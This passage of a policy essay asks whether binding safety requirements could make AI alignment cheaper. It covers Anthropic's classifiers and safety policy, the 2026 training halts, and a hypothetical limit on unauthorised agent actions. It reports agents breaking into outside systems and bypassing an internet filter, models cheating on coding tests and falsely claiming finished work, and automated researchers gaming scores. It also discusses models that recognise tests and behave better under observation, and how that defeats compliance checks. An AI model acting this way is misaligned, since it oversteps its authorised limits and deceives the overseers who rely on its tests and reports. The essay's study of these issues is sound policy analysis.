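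The 40-fold saving in compute came from several changes. An updated classifier and more efficient software cut compute use to about a third. Using a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8. The largest saving, about eightfold, came from replacing the screening classifier with a probe, which looks for signs of harmful content in calculations the main model has already made. The probe takes almost no compute to run and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

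The final system, which was cheaper, did not seem easier to break than the previous generation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation in 695,000 queries, and one in the final system in 198,000. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

Average refusal rates also don't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions. Suppose 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a system refuses one query in 2,000 overall, and nearly all the refusals fall on that 1%, it would refuse about one in 20 of those queries. The percentages also exclude the staff time that Karnofsky describes.

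### How much the policy explains

The policy probably led Anthropic to deploy the classifiers when it did, but it contributed less to the later fall in cost. Anthropic was improving its small models anyway, which made better classifiers possible. Once the company had to run classifiers on a large share of its traffic, it also had a commercial reason to make them cheaper. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would save about $227 million by cutting the extra cost of classifiers from 23.7% to 1%.

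This is still induced innovation, much like the research that made scrubbers cheaper to run, because without the obligation to run the classifiers there would have been no large operating cost to reduce.

The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which reported its own figures and had an interest in showing that its policy worked. There is also no good comparison group. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built their own classifiers for biological weapons. Those companies may have been following their own policies, copying Anthropic, or trying to avoid a scandal, which would have worried them even without a policy.

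Karnofsky himself is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects was worth the company's effort. The same people might have achieved more by protecting a wider range of subjects less thoroughly. The classifiers are filters, so their falling cost is not direct evidence about the cost of alignment.

### Security and unreachable goals

The same policy had mixed results for information security. It required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. The company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are so large.

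Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it distracted from many small improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Employees also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against technically skilled insiders who already had access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the new controls. The dispute shows the value of a clear test, such as the one for car exhaust.

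The policy's higher levels caused more serious trouble. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. Managers saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products to similar effect. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of security "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

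According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven the classifier work disappeared when the goal was impossible to meet. The company could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Anthropic's policy also affected how the company assessed risk. If it declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, the policy would require a slowdown or a pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions. Still, Anthropic decided when its own obligation began, whereas California's 1960 exhaust law left that decision to a state board.

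Karnofsky concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The classifier work and the higher security levels fit this view, but it is easier to judge whether a goal was achievable afterwards than in advance. In 2023, jailbreak resistance might also have looked unachievable.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version also removes the implied duty to pause if safeguards are not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

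In place of that duty, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of testing its systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The company also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did not persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company could not meet the highest requirements. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

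Karnofsky's essay lists several objections. Some critics expect companies to find excuses when safety becomes expensive, so they want commitments to be as tight as possible. By abandoning its commitment first, Anthropic might encourage other companies to lower their standards. Regulators might also dismiss its recommendations for the industry if it does not plan to follow them unless others do too. Finally, version 3.0 requires a roadmap and risk reports but does not ensure that either is good.

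He replies that no leading AI company would have paused for long under such a policy, so the old wording gave false reassurance. This is the commitment problem, with the company regulating itself. He also argues that most of the policy's force came from a public goal that managers supported. Employees who miss a roadmap goal still face embarrassment and a poor performance review.

The classifiers cannot settle this argument, because Anthropic developed them while the implied duty to pause was still in place. Even if few people expected a pause, the possibility of one may have helped staff get resources. Karnofsky acknowledges that whether the roadmap will be as effective is still an open question.

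### The halts of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work later that year, after their models had caused harm. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also paused internal work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, where that work did not meet strengthened controls.

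Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A halt gives a developer a strong reason to build safeguards quickly, because every week of delay is expensive. But in a few weeks a developer can do very little new research, so it mainly applies known methods, such as stricter isolation and closer monitoring. The controls OpenAI had in place by the end of August did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

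OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. As with Anthropic's thresholds, the company itself would decide when it had met that condition.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. A classifier that blocks dangerous user requests would not fix that fault.

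## Whether safety requirements would make alignment cheaper

No government has yet set a binding limit on how often an AI system may act against its developer's or users' intentions, so there are no results to study. The earlier cases do suggest what such a limit would need in order to make alignment cheaper:

1. Regulators can measure whether a system complies.
2. A workable method is within reach.
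3. More research makes that method cheaper.
4. Developers expect the government to enforce the rule.
5. The rule covers rivals abroad.
6. Society can tolerate failures until the method is ready.

The American exhaust limits of 1970 came fairly close to meeting all six conditions. A laboratory could measure exhaust, converters already existed, and imported cars had to pass the same test. Enforcement was the weakest point, but a few more years of smog, though harmful, did not prevent later improvement.

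### Who wants to force safety

The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes closest to proposing technology forcing for AI. He has argued in talks and essays that developers should have to show, before release, that their systems will not cross "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. He compares this with nuclear power, where operators must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Nobody can yet show this kind of safety for a leading AI model, so the requirement would be technology-forcing in the strict sense.

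In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win an AI race. He invokes the Porter hypothesis and writes that Tesla emerged directly from California's electric-car mandate. This overstates the mandate's role, since it did not make batteries cheap. He also cites Cohen and Tubb's review as proof that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but that review was about competitiveness. His evidence from finance is more useful. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for approval by 40%. This shows that rules need not slow an industry down, but not that they make safety cheaper.

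*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) warns against strict early rules because regulators know too little about how a technology will develop. The EU's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long and did not mention large language models. The paper also describes how American regulators narrowed the development of nuclear power. Researchers were exploring dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency.

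The nuclear example is a better argument against best-available-technology standards than against technology forcing, because the commission required what already worked. But it also applies to a forcing rule whose deadline leaves time for only one method. Bryan and Teodoridis prefer making companies liable for the harm they cause, and would restrict development in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms. They think rules that set goals are more likely to succeed than rules that prescribe methods.

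In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety instead of requiring it, through tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, public awards, and a tax reduction for customers who buy certified systems. He bases the proposal on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, and notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1 or 2%.

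Arbel opens with Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. The example shows that a company may develop a safety device without a mandate. It is weaker evidence that competitors will adopt the device voluntarily, because not all of Volvo's did, and a federal law required seat belts in new American cars nine years later. Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and expects them to prepare the ground for later mandates.

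### Measuring compliance

Even a tailpipe test can fail to detect illegal emissions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", software that used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect a test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them at other times.

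Volkswagen had fitted the software to about 11 million cars worldwide. It admitted this only after the EPA and California threatened not to approve its diesels for the following year, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. The limit had been in force for years, and the cars had passed the official test throughout. Volkswagen had engineered them to pass the test because that was cheaper than making a clean diesel that customers would like.

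A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to do so. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for human judges. The same year, Anthropic reported that about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

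OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a similar problem with a training method that cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to reason that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

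*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that the clues that tip a model off to a test can be hard for people to notice. An automated researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model. Models can also work out who wrote a text from details that a human reviewer would not check.

These findings matter most for rules about what a model does when it believes nobody is watching. They matter less for a filter that blocks help with weapons, because testers and attackers send it the same prompts, so detecting a tester is of little use unless the filter can also detect an attacker.

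Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that anyone can directly measure alignment in highly capable systems, because nobody can safely put such a system in a position to cause a disaster and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system.

Combining several substitutes helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it in one of 1,000 cases. If they all miss the same models, all three will pass it in 100 of 1,000. A regulator who assumed independence in that case would underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even with the correct error rate for each test.

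### Whether a method is within reach

In 1970, engineers understood the chemistry of the catalytic converter but still had to make the device durable. AI developers have comparable methods for some faults. The classifiers that Anthropic developed under its own policy already block much of the prohibited help with weapons, and their cost has fallen steeply. For the broader aim of making a model reliably pursue what people intend, Arbel writes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt.

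Bryan and Teodoridis were more hopeful in 2024. They saw growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to align. If so, limiting the size of models could prevent a solution to alignment. They also expected competition to make models somewhat easier to control, because a coding assistant that follows instructions closely is a better product.

Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to check as models improve, and cite figures on how models behave under pressure. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Developers can train against cheating once they see it, so these figures do not show that alignment is out of reach. But neither company had solved the problem by spring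 2026, despite an obvious commercial reason to.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides the best evidence that more research brings better methods. They assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

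Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score on three to five tests of the fault. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

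For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had not been trying to pass. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors that train the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

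In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the Opus model's score on a combined audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, although Anthropic's training covers much more than these ten faults.

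If these results hold up, developers might be able to meet a safety requirement despite the shortage of specialists described earlier, by running more agents instead of bidding up salaries. Cheap research also weakens one argument for a requirement, since developers may do the work without one. The study involved no regulation, so it doesn't measure how much additional research a rule would cause.

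It also leaves the hardest part of alignment unsolved. The agents worked by improving scores, which they could not have done for a fault that was unknown or too rare to test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Faults that appear only after days of independent work would take far longer to study than those that show up in a half-hour experiment.

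Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a test's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

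Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest-looking errors. Training rewards an agent for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. A legal deadline could make this worse if it gave developers a reason to accept a convincing safety argument without looking for flaws. Automated research may therefore make known faults much cheaper to correct, but developers may not be able to tell whether others remain.

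### Enforcement during a race

A developer that expects relief from a safety requirement has little reason to prepare for it. Arbel describes the US federal government as strongly deregulatory. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI policy largely as a race with China and called for fewer state rules. A company that sees this may reasonably think enforcement is unlikely, whatever the statute requires.

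Abiri replies that giving up safety gains a country very little in such a race. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, a country that drops its safety rules accepts a lasting risk for a brief advantage. This is a good reason for a government to enforce a rule, but the commitment problem depends on what officials will believe when the deadline arrives. A short lead may even make them more anxious, because a delay of a few months could erase it.

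Past cases suggest that enforcement is more likely after visible harm, such as the deaths from vinyl chloride, and when the penalty would not close down an industry. The least credible rule is probably one that would stop a country's leading developer from operating.

### Rivals abroad

A country can apply its limit to foreign developers that sell there, as the United States did with foreign cars. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to disclose how they built and tested a model before offering it in the country, and business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. The government would not need to pursue a developer overseas, because business customers would have to check that the model was registered. If somebody discovered a serious danger in a model,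 the government could also take it off the market by suspending its registration.

Hadfield's register would require disclosure rather than a particular level of safety, but a government could add a limit. Arbel's tax reduction for buyers would reach foreign companies in a similar way. He points to American energy-efficiency credits, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

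Controlling sales would protect a country less from dangerous AI than it did from dirty cars. A dirty car harms people near where it is driven, so keeping it out of the country keeps out most of its pollution. But a foreign developer could train and use a dangerous model in its own country and still cause harm in others. Anyone can also copy a model whose weights are public, which leaves the government no seller to hold responsible.

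China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Abiri argues that it is not the unregulated rival American companies describe. He cites an account that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, which suggests that China has been willing to hold back a leading product. But those rules include content reviews, and a government's willingness to control what chatbots say does not necessarily mean it would adopt another country's limit on what agents may do.

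Foreign competition would be less of a problem if technology-forcing succeeded. If research in one country produced a method that made an aligned model nearly as cheap and capable as an unaligned one, developers elsewhere would have little reason not to use it. Foreign competition threatens the policy most in the years before then, when only regulated developers bear the cost.

### Failures before the deadline

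Carmakers could go on selling dirty cars while they developed clean ones. A technology-forcing rule for AI can work the same way if the failures are biased answers, invented facts or minor unauthorised actions. Developers see these failures, correct them, and have better methods by the deadline.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that other sciences recover from bad judgements because somebody eventually tests the idea and finds the mistake, but that the most dangerous AI failures do not allow this. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a developer to release a powerful misaligned system, people may discover the mistake through a catastrophe, when it is too late to correct it.

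Russell's proposal avoids the waiting period by forbidding release until the developer has made its case that the system is safe. That protects the public better than a distant deadline, but it is harder to enforce, because every month without a solution costs the developer sales and gives the government a reason to relent. It also would not prevent accidents inside the company before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. To address the gravest risks, a rule would have to restrict what developers may train and run internally, and that restriction might not soon lead to a technical solution.

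### What formal models add

Many AI products involve two companies, a general developer that trains the model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a government regulates one or both.

In the simplest version, the developer raises safety from zero to *x* at a cost of *c₀x²*. The specialist then raises it to *y* at a cost of *c₁(y − x)²*. Customers pay *ry* for the product, so a safer one earns more, and the two companies share the revenue. The table sets *c₀*, *c₁* and *r* to 1 and splits the revenue equally:

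| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the developer stops investing in safety because the law makes the specialist do the work, and the final product is slightly less safe than without a rule. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and safety can fall by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

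When the government sets a minimum for both companies, each can rely on the other's investment, and both earn more. This helps explain why a developer might ask for regulation. But the result depends on customers paying for safety. If the danger falls mainly on outsiders, as with exhaust, the companies would bear the cost without the extra revenue.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several specialists that compete with each other. In the model, safety improves with diminishing returns as companies collect more training data. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never lowers investment in safety, and raises it if the standard requires more safety than the market would provide. He attributes the different result to modeling competition and bargaining in more detail. However, a very strict standard can reduce profits so much that specialists stop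 using the developer's AI model or the developer leaves the market.

Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks, so they apply to errors such as bad advice from a travel company's chatbot. They give little guidance on whether a strict rule for the most dangerous models would be worth its cost.

Neither model allows research to make safety cheaper. Laufer and colleagues fix the cost coefficients *c₀* and *c₁*, and Tsoy fixes both the price of training data and the rate at which data reduces accidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that accidents are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Cutting them by half then takes four times as much data, and cutting them by nine tenths takes 100 times as much. A strict standard looks ruinously expensive under these assumptions because companies can only spend more on the same method, whereas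 technology forcing relies on their finding a different one.

In the first model, a developer that must reach a minimum level *m* spends *c₀m²*. A research discovery that halved *c₀* would save it *c₀m²/2*, so doubling the required level would make the discovery worth four times as much. This reward for research disappears if the standard is so strict that the developer would rather leave the market or lobby for a repeal than comply.

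*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lends some support to Arbel's preference for rewards. In its model, teams race for a large prize, and a team that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a disaster. When ignoring safety doubles a team's speed and the chance of disaster is between 50% and 83%, teams tend to ignore safety even though everyone would do better with caution. Below 50%, speed is better for society in the model, so punishing unsafe teams holds back useful innovation. Rewards for safe teams avoid this problem.

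But a disaster in this model harms only the team that caused it, which loses its winnings. If it also harmed the public, caution would be worthwhile at much lower probabilities of disaster, and punishment would less often be excessive. The rewards and punishments also come from other teams rather than a government, and they affect only how fast a team moves, so here too the cost of safety stays the same.

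### A worked requirement

An AI agent takes an unauthorised action when it does something outside the limits its user or operator has set, such as opening a private account or disabling a monitor. This kind of fault led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose agents now take a seriously unauthorised action once in 200 tasks, and a government adopts this rule in 2027. These figures are invented.

| Part of the rule | Content |
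|---|---|
| Limit | At most one serious unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks |
| Usefulness | The agent must complete at least 80% of the tasks, so it cannot pass by doing nothing |
| Test | An independent laboratory sets secret tasks and replaces them regularly |
| Deadline | January 2030, after a year's trial with a small share of customers |
| Penalty | The developer may not sell agents that work unsupervised |
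| Fallback | It may sell agents that ask a person before any action affecting outside systems |

The limit requires a fiftyfold improvement, but the regulator can test for it. If an agent commits no violations in *n* independent tasks, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a violation. A limit of one in a million would require 3 million tasks, and few laboratories could write that many realistic ones.

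Like respirators under the vinyl chloride rule, the fallback lets a developer that misses the limit stay in business, but with lower earnings. Suppose a developer would earn $600 million a year less from supervised agents. Research that costs $150 million and has an even chance of success would then be expected to pay for itself in the first year if the developer puts the chance of enforcement above 50%. A $100 million fine in place of the sales restriction would not justify the research even if enforcement were certain.

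The trial year guards against repeating the mistake regulators made with truck brakes, where a device worked in tests but failed in daily use. The government could also weaken the ratchet effect by promising not to change the limit for several years.

Test recognition is a bigger threat to this rule. Suppose an agent recognises a share *w* of the test tasks, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves normally in the rest. The laboratory then measures

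*measured rate = (1 − w) × true rate*

An agent with a true rate of one in 200 would pass if it recognised 98% of the tests. Its developer could therefore comply without any improvement in ordinary use, and might not even know that this was the reason. Developers have several honest and dishonest ways to meet the limit:

| Developer's response | Effect in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Give the agent fewer permissions | Fewer violations, but a less useful agent |
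| Add a monitor that blocks suspicious actions | Fewer violations of the kinds the monitor recognises |
| Train the agent to respect limits in unfamiliar situations | Fewer violations of many kinds |
| Train it on tasks that resemble the test | Possibly little change |
| Train it in ways that make tests easier to recognise | No improvement, and false confidence |

To discourage the last two responses, the regulator needs an equivalent of the West Virginia road test. Auditors could examine a random sample of real tasks, while protecting customers' privacy, and compare the rate of violations with the rate found in the laboratory. If the gap were large, the developer would lose its approval. Developers would then have a strong reason to make agents behave well outside the laboratory, at least for violations common enough to appear in a sample and that auditors can recognise.

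Even an honest developer would choose the cheapest way to comply, which may well be a better monitor. The rule could then make safeguards cheaper and leave alignment as expensive as before. A regulator that wanted progress on alignment could set a second, looser limit on violations and test the agent against it with the outside monitors switched off, in a sealed environment where violations do no harm. This would reward developers for training that changes the agent itself. But an agent could more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test, and auditors could not check the result against real use, where the monitors are on.
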